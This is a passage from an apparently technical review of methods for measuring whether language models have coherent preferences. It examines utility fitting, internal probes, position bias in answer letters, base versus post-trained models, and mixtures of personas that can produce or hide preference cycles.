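Mazeika and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. They compared the scores with each model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation with MMLU was 75.6% for utility-model accuracy and 87.3% for average confidence. Cycles became rarer as MMLU scores rose.

For comparison, the same analysis was run on simulated answers that were "A" or "B" with equal probability. The fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of the held-out choices for the random answers and 92.0% for GPT-4o. Average confidence was 58.7% for the random answers and 90.3% for GPT-4o.

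A coin-flipper has no preferences, but it scores 58.7% rather than 50% because each pair gets only a small number of answers. Twenty coin flips usually don't split exactly ten and ten, and the more common side gets 58.8% of them on average. With 20 answers to each question, a model's average confidence is therefore better compared with about 59% than with 50%.

The figures for cycles are harder to interpret. The paper states that the chance of a cycle drops below 1% in the largest models, but it gives GPT-4o's result as a "log probability of cycles" of −1.61. The plot's axis is labelled as a base-10 logarithm, which would make GPT-4o's cycle rate about 2.5%. The lowest value marked on the axis is −2.0, or 1%, so some other model may have done better. The random answers have a log probability of −0.484, which converts to 33%, but independent coin flips should produce a cycle in only 25% of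 triples.

Using natural logarithms would make the mismatch worse, since the random answers would then have a cycle rate of 62%. The way the software counts ten–ten ties may explain some of the gap. The main text refers readers to an appendix for the method, but in the NeurIPS version that appendix discusses the study's limitations instead. It seems safe to conclude that GPT-4o's choices contain far fewer cycles than random ones, but we do not put much weight on the exact rates.

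Accuracy is also high with other sets of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities to smaller sets of 136 to 168 outcomes and held out 5% of the pairs. Accuracy was above 85% in all 28 combinations of model and subject area.

We can't tell from the correlation with MMLU alone whether preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, or whether models only get better at reporting them. Mazeika and colleagues present the correlation as evidence that coherent preferences "emerge with scale", but both tests require a model to match an option to a letter, so a model that does this unreliably will tend to do badly on both. A small model might have much the same ranking as a large one and express it with more errors.

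### Looking for utilities inside the network

Another experiment partly avoids this problem because it does not rely only on the letter that the model produces. Mazeika and colleagues gave a model the text of a single outcome and recorded its hidden states (the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next). They then trained linear probes, which multiply each of these numbers by a weight and add up the results, to output a Thurstonian mean and variance for the outcome. Training adjusted the weights until the resulting utilities matched the model's recorded choices as closely as possible.

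In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model Mazeika and colleagues tested, the probe predicted choices little better than chance. The probes were more accurate in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and their accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices as the models got larger. Accuracy also improved in deeper layers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain representations of utility.

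The network's activity contains information about how an outcome will fare in later comparisons even when the text presents only that outcome, with no Option A or Option B. This is evidence that the ranking is not just a product of the question format.

A probe's success is weaker evidence that the model uses this information as a utility. The probe can succeed by using anything that correlates with the choices, such as how expensive an item is or how pleasant people would find an event. Tracking both would help a network predict human writing. The improvement with size is also hard to interpret, because larger models tend to represent most things more clearly and have more numbers in each hidden state for a probe to use. To test whether utility is special, one could check whether probes for it improve faster with size than probes for other properties of the same outcomes.

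### No base checkpoint in the sample

An appendix lists the 33 models used in most of the paper's experiments and describes them as "chat models". The open ones all have "Chat", "Instruct" or "it" (for instruction-tuned) in their names, and the proprietary ones are assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No base checkpoint appears in the list. This is easy to miss because some plots shorten the names, labelling Llama-2-7B-Chat as "Llama 2 7B", for example.

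The 92.0% accuracy, the trend with MMLU and the probe results are therefore all findings about post-trained models. They may carry over to base models, and the paper gives a reason to think some would. It finds that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggests that this is because they learned from overlapping pretraining data. If so, the base checkpoints should already share much of the same ranking. But similar post-training could also have made the assistants alike, and a sample of only assistants cannot separate the two explanations.

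### What the random baseline rules out

The comparison with random answers rules out the possibility that GPT-4o picks letters at random, since no set of utilities could then predict 92% of its choices on new pairs. Mazeika and colleagues describe the contrast as "clearly distinguishing coherent value systems from noise". We agree that the choices are not noise, but things other than a coherent value system can also produce orderly choices, and at least two of them are especially plausible for a base model.

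The Thurstonian model describes a single chooser whose utilities vary between questions, but the same formula applies to a crowd of people whose utilities never change. Suppose each answer comes from a different person, and people's utilities for each outcome follow independent normal distributions. The share of answers in favour of x is then exactly Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)). In the worked example, the 92% could come from one chooser who picks the mug on 8% of occasions, or from a crowd in which 8% of people firmly prefer the mug. Twenty answers from separate contexts would look the same either way. The model could fit the answers very well even if nobody in the crowd had the fitted utilities.

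The other possibility is that the model has learned a ranking without preferring the outcomes it ranks higher, as the deflationary view holds. A program that followed a stored ranking of the 500 outcomes would have an average confidence of 100%, no cycles and nearly perfect accuracy. It would beat the random baseline by more than GPT-4o does, so beating that baseline is not evidence against this explanation.

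Other baselines would be more informative. Researchers could fit utilities to answers from many people, one answer from each, and compare the coherence scores with a model's. They could also measure how many of the model's choices they can predict from simple properties of the outcomes, such as market price or how pleasant people rate them. If either baseline did about as well as the model's own fitted utilities, a high coherence score would give little reason to think the model had preferences of its own.

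## Getting a choice out of a text predictor

Every coherence score is calculated from letter answers, which a base model may not give. The prompt that Mazeika and colleagues used lists two outcomes and ends with "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'." An assistant nearly always complies, but a base model predicts how the document continues, and in many documents no answer follows such an instruction. In a printed questionnaire, for example, the next question would follow.

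### What follows the instruction

A base model may also write a letter that isn't an answer. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes base models that continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then ask whether this answer is true or false. The paper points out that such a continuation fits the text even when the text clearly instructs the reader to answer correctly. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a method for evaluating base models, stops the output whenever "Problem:" appears, because some models ran on into another question. This keeps stray text out of the answer, but it doesn't show whose answer it is. A model that writes as the author of a quiz might give "B" because an answer key would list it, not because anyone in the document wants the money.

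*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2025) measures how much probability models put on the words that would count as an answer. In one task, the text describes a bag of red and blue marbles and stops just before naming the colour of a marble someone draws. Eight base models put between 30% and 54% of their probability on the two colours, while the post-trained versions put between 54% and nearly 100% on them. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the post-trained models were also told to match the numbers in the text. The wording of the task mattered too, as the same base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid answers when the text called for a whole number from a stated range.

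Lovering and colleagues set aside cases where the total probability of the valid labels is as low as 30%, because it is unclear whether the model has picked up the intended task. The same caution seems sensible for preferences. Suppose a base model gives "A" a probability of 2% and "B" a probability of 1%. It favours "A" by two to one, but 97% of the time it would write something else. Buchanan and Foster call the total the completeness index, which would be 0.03 here. Despite its name, the index does not test completeness in the usual sense.

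### Ways to read the choice

Sampling is the simplest method and the only one that works with most closed models. The researcher lets the model write, looks for a letter and repeats. Sampling also shows what comes after the letter, so a reader could notice that "A" was part of a joke. But with 20 answers, the researcher can measure the share for each option only in steps of five percentage points, and the base model in the last example would produce, on average, fewer than one usable letter in 20 attempts.

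With an open model, a researcher can instead read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly and divide each by their sum. This takes one run of the network for each order of the options and has no sampling noise. In the example it gives 67% for "A", which looks like a moderate preference unless the researcher also reports that 97% of the probability went to other continuations. The method also ignores any text that would follow the letter, so the "A" in "A. This is a common mistake" would count as a real choice.

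A third method, from Luan and colleagues, leaves the lettered options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to complete statements, such as "The capital of China is Beijing" and "The capital of China is Shanghai". They judged the method by how steadily scores rose during training, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when every later checkpoint scores higher. For a model with one billion parameters, the correlation on MMLU rose from 0.64 with option letters to 0.85 with full statements. For a two-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, and on a Chinese exam it fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Full statements therefore seem to help most when a model can't yet use the letters reliably.

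For preferences, one could compare the probabilities a model assigns to "Given the choice, I would take the $5,000" and "Given the choice, I would take the ceramic mug". The order of the options would no longer matter, but the length of each outcome and the frequency of its words would. A more serious problem is that this method can guarantee a perfect coherence score. If the opening words are always the same and never mention the alternative, each outcome has one fixed probability, and always picking the more probable outcome can never produce a cycle. A model can only fail the test if the text names both options, and then their order matters again.

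Any of these methods can be combined with few-shot prompting, which puts a few answered questions before the real one so that a letter becomes the natural continuation. In *Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models*, Karanikolopoulos (2026) tested how well this works on five base models. He used questions with two options and a correct answer, and recorded how often a model chose the same option in both orders. On trivial questions, the models chose the same option at least 95% of the time without any examples. The table shows the results for WinoGrande, a harder set in which a model must choose which of two nouns makes sense in a sentence.

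| Base model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 15% | 52% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 69% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% | 82% | 90% |

A single example provides most of the gain, which suggests that the examples mainly teach the format. But they do not always reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five examples made it worse in several models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, while adding "Let's think step by step" reduced it in almost all of them.

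Chan and colleagues warn that a model may copy the mix of answer letters in the examples. In a preference test, an example in which someone takes money over a mug also gives evidence of what sort of person is answering, and the model's later choices may reflect that person. Factual questions with equal numbers of "A" and "B" answers would reveal less, although they might still suggest a conscientious pupil taking a quiz.

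### How position bias can hide a preference

Suppose a base model slightly favours a kayak over a horse but has a strong bias towards answering "A". We can measure both effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "A" to the probability of "B". If the bias contributes 4 and the content of the options contributes 0.5 in the kayak's favour, the log-odds of "A" are 4.5 when the kayak is Option A and 3.5 when the horse is.

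- Kayak first: P(kayak) = 1 / (1 + e^−4.5) = 98.9%
- Kayak second: P(kayak) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^−3.5) = 2.9%
- Average of the two orders: 50.9%

With ten samples in each order, the kayak and the horse tie at ten each 69% of the time. The kayak comes out ahead 23% of the time and the horse 8%. A model with the same habit but no leaning would tie 72% of the time, so 20 answers are hardly enough to tell the two models apart. The kayak's expected lead would reach two standard errors only after more than 900 answers.

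The exact probabilities show the kayak's lead at once, but its size depends on how the researcher combines them. Averaging the kayak's probabilities in the two orders gives 50.9%. Averaging its log-odds, which are 4.5 and −3.5, cancels the habit and gives 0.5, which is a probability of 62.2%. If the fitted utilities matched these figures, the pair would add about 2 points out of 100 to μ-decisiveness with the first method and 24 with the second.

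The effect on a whole ranking could be even larger. If every neighbouring pair of outcomes had a gap of this size, and the gaps added up, exact probabilities would yield a perfect ranking. With 20 samples per pair, most neighbours would tie, and a quarter of the rest would be ranked the wrong way round. The same network could therefore look coherent or incoherent depending on whether its choices are read from exact probabilities or from samples. This matters when interpreting figures such as the 10.1% for strict monotonicity that Ajayi and colleagues report for GLM-4.5 Base.

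Exact probabilities also have a weakness. They almost never tie, so one outcome will almost always come out ahead, even if only because "kayak" is the rarer word. A tiny lead in one pair means little. Many such leads are informative if they are consistent with each other, but even then they may only rank the outcomes by some property of the wording.

The example also assumes that the habit has the same strength in every question. Buchanan and Foster assume this too when they estimate risk preferences from logits, using a constant for position and further terms for the content of each option. One way to measure the habit is to offer the same option under both letters. Their index for this test is 1 when the two letters are equally likely, and the model in our example would score 0.04. Across the twelve models they studied, scores on this test were among the two lowest of six tests of rationality,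 while transitivity scores were perfect or nearly perfect. They conclude that presentation changes the strength of a preference more than its direction, and affects the observed choice only near indifference. For a model with a habit of 4, however, "near indifference" includes every pair with a content signal below 4.

### Does a fixed letter mean indifference?

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over the two orders. They argue that a model that always picks "A" or always picks "B" for some pair is using the letter to express indifference, since the format gives it no other way. In their example, GPT-4o always answers "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever comes first. When they raise the money to $10,000 or lower it to $1,000, the model chooses by content. They also find that averaging over the orders makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices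 much better across a wide range of models.

Averaging over both orders is clearly better than using one, but the evidence does not establish that a model expresses indifference when it picks the same letter in both. A fixed habit of favoring one letter would produce the same pattern. If the habit favors "A" with a strength of 4, the model answers "A" in both orders when the content signal is well below 4 and follows the content when the signal is well above 4. Removing the habit would improve the fit under either explanation. The difference matters for base models because a model with a strong habit and weak content signals could have a full ranking of the outcomes, and averaged samples would record most of it as indifference.

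Karanikolopoulos also interprets answers that change with the order of the options as indifference, because they come with a small gap between the two options' averaged probabilities. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If a model favours a different option in each order, each option's average must lie between 25% and 75%, so the gap can't exceed 50 percentage points however strong the position bias is. He has more persuasive evidence from answers that stay the same, whose accuracy rises from about 55–60% where the gap is smallest to nearly 100% where it is largest.

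He also compared base models with their post-trained versions on questions about social stereotypes, and found that training for safe and helpful behaviour made the answers depend more on the order of the options. He interprets this as suppression of a preference that remains largely intact. An assistant that gives the same letter in both orders may therefore be avoiding a sensitive choice rather than being indifferent.

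### What happened to survey answers

These problems appeared in research on opinion surveys before the work on utilities began. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and took the normalised probabilities of the answer labels as the responses. All the models leaned towards the answer labelled "A". This bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong after instruction tuning as before. It persisted when "A" was not the first label, so the letter had an effect apart from its position.

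They then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. The base models' answers became almost uniform, regardless of the model's size or the question. Americans split about evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models' answers showed no such difference. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were not reliably closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest, was nearer to the census than to a uniform answer on only 6 of the 25 questions.

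The base models may have taken some account of what the questions said, even though their results were nearly uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged probabilities, and the kayak example shows that a strong habit can shrink a real leaning to an average of 50.9%. Averaging log-odds instead might reveal some small but consistent leanings, although the answers still wouldn't resemble the census if those leanings pointed away from it.

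Later results are mixed. After seeing a few examples, the base models that Karanikolopoulos tested chose the same option in both orders for most of the harder questions, too consistently for their answers to be nearly random. But his questions had correct answers, while a census question about the respondent has none unless the text says who the respondent is. Post-training has not removed order effects either. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved the average response of Phi-3-mini-Instruct, a small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model favoured options later in the list, so a correction that assumes a preference for the first option would make its answers worse.

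### Position bias and the trend in cycles

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, provide some of the best evidence on how position bias affects a coherence score. They tested 20 assistants by having them choose between two tasks and then start the chosen one. One set of tasks was Quora-style questions, and the other was professional work from the GDPval benchmark. The researchers say they could not test which preferences come from pretraining because they had no access to the assistants' base versions.

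More capable models had fewer cycles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Wang and colleagues then excluded models with a strong position bias, which would choose one position at least 76% of the time when two options were equally attractive. Among the remaining 14 models, the correlation was −0.60 and still statistically significant, but the rank correlation was not significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25 and far from significant. At least for those tasks, the trend may largely reflect weaker models choosing by position.

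Measured position biases are large enough to make the kayak example realistic. Wang and colleagues report them in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, and log-odds of 4 correspond to about 695 points. On the professional tasks, Mistral Large had a bias of 716 points and Llama 3.3 70B had one of 964, which multiplies the odds of the first option by 257. Models that reason before answering had an average bias of about 100 points, compared with 417 for the others. For some models, the bias changed direction between the two sets of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option on the Quora questions and the first on the professional tasks, so a researcher can't measure a model's bias on one set of questions and subtract it from the results on another.

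Wang and colleagues consider the results with all 20 models more representative. They argue that preferences with cycles are incoherent whether the cause is position bias or an inconsistent utility function. This is reasonable if the concern is that someone could exploit the model, since a trader who controls the order of the options can profit from either. It is less convincing if the question is whether the model has a ranking. When each pair appears in one random order, a model that always answers "A" is in effect choosing outcomes at random, and it looks inconsistent because about a quarter of its triples form cycles. If each pair is instead sampled equally in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues do, the same model ties on every pair and looks indifferent.

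### Is the letter an attempt to answer?

Chan and colleagues object to testing base models at all, and even a perfect correction for position would not answer their objection. They argue that researchers should judge a model by what it was trained to do. Suppose a program trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones guesses the sex of older patients less accurately than that of younger ones. This would not show that such programs are biased in judging sex, because nobody trained this one to judge it. Similarly, base models are trained to produce probable text, so their correct answers are by-products and their errors are not failed attempts to answer correctly.

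The case study begins with two known mechanisms in language models. One picks out a name the text has not repeated, and the other copies the words that followed a name earlier. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," these mechanisms would produce "Sam made dinner", which is a valid conclusion. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, they would produce "Ann had lunch", which does not follow.

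Chan and colleagues gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Most models usually gave the predicted continuation for both kinds. The exceptions tended to make small slips, such as using the wrong tense, and did not seem to be avoiding the fallacy. The results fit the proposed mechanisms, but the researchers did not examine the models' internals to confirm them. They also tested no post-trained models, so the results don't show that assistants do better.

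Developers choose high-quality text for pretraining, but Chan and colleagues argue that this need not teach a model to be correct, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. In the pretraining data for OLMo 2, they found a worked example of a common mistake about supply and demand, and another of a flawed solution to a probability problem. They accept that pretraining data may also include instructions with good answers, but note that developers do not systematically remove the bad ones, whereas they try to in post-training. This argument is weaker for a model like Olmo 3 Base, whose mid-training includes text that developers had already selected for post-training.

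The objection applies well to low coherence scores, since letters that belong to jokes or deliberate mistakes could create cycles that reflect nobody's preferences. It is weaker against high scores. If the fitted utilities predict new choices well, the regularity is real even though training did not aim at it. Even the tumour program would have to contain information about sex if it guessed sex accurately. It is still unclear what the regularity consists of, but the case study suggests a control. Changing one premise there separated logic from copying because the two predicted different conclusions. Similarly, a researcher could keep the same pairs of outcomes but ask which one the respondent would rather avoid. If the model is comparing how desirable the outcomes are, its choices should reverse. If it keeps choosing the $5,000 over the mug under both wordings, it may be naming the more striking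 item, and both sets of answers could still fit a utility function perfectly.

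## What mixing many personas does to the scores

Suppose that every letter a base model gives is a sincere answer, with no jokes and no habit of choosing "A". On the simulator view, those answers could still come from many personas, because each question in a standard test starts a new context. If persona k answers with probability wₖ and prefers X to Y with probability Pₖ(X ≻ Y), the researcher will record a preference of

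P(X ≻ Y) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(X ≻ Y)

where the weights wₖ add up to 1. The usual coherence scores depend only on these pooled probabilities. Pooling can make consistent personas look incoherent, and it can also make a crowd of personas who disagree look like one agent with a single utility function.

### Consistent personas can produce a cycle

Suppose three equally weighted personas rank three outcomes, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two personas prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The pooled choices therefore form a cycle in which each preference has a probability of 2/3, even though each persona's own ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

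If the persona who ranks them X, Y, Z instead has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, X beats Y 80% of the time, Y beats Z 80% of the time, and X beats Z only 60% of the time. The majority choices now form the ranking X, Y, Z instead of a cycle. But if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, the gap between X and Z should be the widest of the three, so X should beat Z most often. Strong stochastic transitivity formalizes this: if X beats Y and Y beats Z at least half the time, it requires X to beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates, which here is 80%.

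However, a violation does not always mean there is a mixture of personas. A single ranking guarantees strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise is the same for every outcome, and the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose one chooser has a clear idea of the value of a kayak (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.2) and a mug (mean 0, standard deviation 0.2), but only a vague idea of the value of a sealed prize (mean 1, standard deviation 3). The prize beats the kayak 53% of the time and the kayak beats the mug 99.8% of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires the prize to beat the mug at least 99.8% of the time, but it does so only 63% of the time.

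Unequal noise can't explain the 80–80–60 pattern, but a mixture of personas can. In a Thurstonian model with independent noise, the rate at which X beats Z can be lower than the larger of the other two rates, but not lower than the smaller, which here is 80%. This is because the gap in means between X and Z is the sum of the other two gaps, while the standard deviation of the difference between X and Z is at most the sum of the other two standard deviations.

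### A crowd can look like one agent

The opposite can also happen, as the earlier example of a crowd with unchanging utilities showed. The same holds if each persona is noisy as well. Say that outcome x has a shared value mₓ. Each persona's own utility for x is mₓ plus a deviation with variance τ², and each time the persona answers, fresh noise with variance σ² adds to that utility. If all the deviations and noise terms are normal and independent, each outcome contributes σ² + τ² to the variance of the difference. With Δm = mₓ − mᵧ,

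P(x ≻ y) = Φ(Δm / √(2σ² + 2τ²))

This is exactly a Thurstonian model. With Δm = 1, σ = 0.3 and τ = 1, the denominator is √2.18, or about 1.48, and the crowd chooses x about 75% of the time. A single agent whose utilities equal the shared values, and whose noise has a standard deviation of √1.09 (about 1.04), would give the same 75% and would match the crowd on every other pair.

If we could question one persona at a time, we would see that most of the apparent indecision is disagreement between personas. About 24% of the personas prefer y to x, and a persona asked about this pair repeatedly gives its usual answer about 93% of the time on average.

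The deviations do not have to be independent. For example, someone who likes the outdoors may value both a kayak and a tent more than average. As long as the deviations are jointly normal, x wins more than half the time exactly when its shared value is higher than the other option's, so no cycle can appear. Cycles require more lopsided disagreement, such as that among the three camps in the voting paradox.

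The table shows scores for three mixtures, calculated as in the earlier three-outcome example by predicting each pair from the other two. In the last row, the shared values of neighbouring outcomes are one unit apart.

| Mixture | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Average confidence | Cycle rate | Utility-model accuracy | μ-decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rankings, equal weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
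| Same rankings, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 73% | 0% | 33% | 35 |
| Shared values plus normal deviations | 75% | 75% | 91% | 80% | 0% | 100% | 61 |

Accuracy is low in the middle row even though there is no cycle. X beats Y by a wide margin but beats Z by a narrow one, so a fit to those two pairs puts Z above Y, which is wrong.

### What a fixed mixture cannot do

Mixtures can't explain every cycle. A persona with a strict ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X". Averaging over personas with fixed weights therefore gives

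P(X ≻ Y) + P(Y ≻ Z) + P(Z ≻ X) ≤ 2

Noise in a persona's utilities does not affect the limit of 2, because each draw of utilities gives a ranking. The probabilities around the cycle add up to exactly 2 for the equal-weight mixture and for the mixture with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4). If each of the three preferences in a cycle had a probability of 0.8, the sum would be 2.4, which no fixed mixture of consistent personas could produce.

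With three outcomes, for any probabilities that satisfy the limit and the matching one for the reverse cycle, some mixture of rankings can reproduce them. The fact that a mixture could have produced a mild cycle is therefore weak evidence that one did.

The bound also assumes that the same weights apply to all three pairs. This is doubtful for a text predictor, because the question itself is evidence about who is answering. For example, a model might mix two personas, a shopper who ranks $5,000 above the kayak and the kayak above the mug, and a joker with the reverse ranking. The joker has a weight of 10% when the choice is between the money and the kayak, or between the kayak and the mug. But hardly anyone seriously asks whether a person would rather have a mug than $5,000, so that question sounds like a joke, and the joker's weight rises to 70%. The money then beats the kayak 90% of the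 time, the kayak beats the mug 90% of the time, and the mug beats the money 70% of the time. The sum is 2.5, which exceeds the bound even though both personas are consistent.

A sum above 2 therefore rules out a fixed mixture of consistent personas, but not a mixture whose weights depend on which options are being compared. The sum is informative only if each option appears equally often in both positions, because position bias can also create cycles.

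### Evidence from seven post-trained models

Chawla and colleagues tested whether real models' choices look more like a mixture or like one noisy ranking. They used seven open models, all post-trained, and four tasks with 50 items each. In the two judgement tasks, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, the latter taken from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. In the two tasks with correct answers, they chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The models answered every pair in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters labelling the options.

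To test for a single ranking, the researchers first computed each item's average win rate against all the others. They then fitted a never-decreasing curve, with no other limits on its shape, to predict how often one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers and measured each set's average violation of strong stochastic transitivity. They rejected the single ranking if the average violation in the model's real answers was larger than in almost all of the simulated sets.

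They rejected it in nearly every case, and the result held when they analysed each wording and order separately. The size of the effect varied widely. In these separate analyses, the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities and by 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ranking can explain the choices, whatever the form of the noise. They assume that the noise has the same distribution for every item, and their test uses one curve for all pairs. A chooser who is vague about some items and clear about others, as in the sealed prize example, could have a single ranking and still fail the test. Some of their examples are stronger evidence against a single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than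 an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No Thurstonian model with independent noise can produce this cycle. However, 50 items form 19,600 triples, so one example does not show how common such cycles are.

### Counting the rankings in a mixture

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, which they call components. Component k has a weight πₖ, a score θ for each item, and a probability αₖ of choosing at random:

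P(x ≻ y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) e^θₓₖ / (e^θₓₖ + e^θᵧₖ)]

The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ). Two equally weighted components count as 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4. In the table, a dagger marks a fit that failed the researchers' convergence checks.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
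|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97† | 1.11 |

Adding components always makes the data easier to fit, so Chawla and colleagues also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities, even though the fits found several components for most models there too. The single ranking in this comparison gave every item the same noise variance, so one ranking with a separate variance for each item might predict just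 as well as the mixture.

In eight of the 28 combinations, the fit found only one component, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ranking there too. The violations in those eight apparently don't come from a mixture of the kind this method can detect. Unequal noise is one possible cause.

The component counts are uncertain. When the researchers simulated data from known mixtures, they recovered one to three components well but did worse with five. Recovery also failed when most choices were random, or when there were many components with similar rankings. Several of the highest counts are close to five, the maximum the method allows. Different mixtures can also produce the same pairwise choices. For example, a mixture of half X > Y > Z and half Z > Y > X splits every pair evenly, and so does a mixture of half Y > X > Z and half Z > X > Y. Which of these mixtures the method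 returns depends on its built-in assumptions.

Some components have a natural interpretation. The researchers applied the same method to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found an effective number of 2.57. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, reflects a tendency to spare children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, reflects a tendency to spare doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's only component resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but the two main components of Gemma 3 12B fit neither description. DeepSeek-R1 14B has an effective number of 4.89, but it would be odd to conclude that one network contains more moral viewpoints than a large sample of people.

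The factual tasks give another reason for caution. Four of the seven models clearly had more than one component for city populations, which don't depend on anyone's values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, as opposed to the plural values they see in the moral task. A very uncertain estimate of one city's population could produce much the same pattern. We cannot tell from this analysis whether several components reflect different values or different mistakes, so finding several in a base model would not by itself show that personas with different preferences were answering.

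Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and they leave independent evidence for the components to future work. They tested no base models, but their motivation, that pretraining text comes from millions of people with incompatible values, seems to apply at least as well to base models.

### Asking the same persona twice

Repeated questions can distinguish a mixture of personas from a single noisy agent if the same persona answers all of them. Suppose a researcher asks about the same pair twice in one context, swapping the positions of the options the second time. A single agent that chooses x 75% of the time, with new noise on each question, would pick the same option both times in about 63% of cases. A persona drawn from the crowd with a 75% preference for x would do so in about 90% of cases.

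Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) provide some relevant evidence from two base models, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They prompted a base model with "Tell me about yourself" to generate about 10,000 life stories, then matched stories to real survey respondents by traits such as age and race. They asked each resulting persona six to eight opinion questions in a row, keeping earlier questions and answers in the prompt. One of their measures was Cronbach's alpha, which is close to zero when a person's answers to different questions are unrelated and rises as they become more correlated. On a survey about food and medicine, alpha was 0.71 for Llama-3-70B and 0.78 for people.

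This is far more consistency than independent noise would produce, but the model could see its earlier answers and might have continued a run of similar letters. Other results from the same survey make this a serious possibility. A plain list of traits with no life story gave an alpha of 0.68, which is nearly as high. With Mixtral, randomly matched stories reproduced the correlations between people's answers slightly better than carefully matched ones did, although each random match could pair a life story with someone else's traits. The survey platform in *Anamnesis* (2026) also keeps earlier answers in the prompt by default, to make a persona's beliefs consistent, so its data would have the same problem.

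Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this influence directly in 22 models, including three base models. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and recorded how this changed the model's answer to another question about chess. In the base models, an inserted "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for 63%, 74% and 93% of question pairs. The average change in probability was between 7 and 15 percentage points.

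If a base model mixes many personas, an inserted answer should also have some influence, because it is evidence about who is responding. But whether that influence favors "Yes" or "No" should depend on what the questions mean. The 93% figure for Mistral 7B looks more like a general tendency to repeat "Yes". In each of the three base models, Armstrong removed most of the effect by removing a single direction in the network's internal activity, the same one for every topic. This also suggests something more general than an inference about a respondent's opinions, though the strength of the effect varied with the questions.

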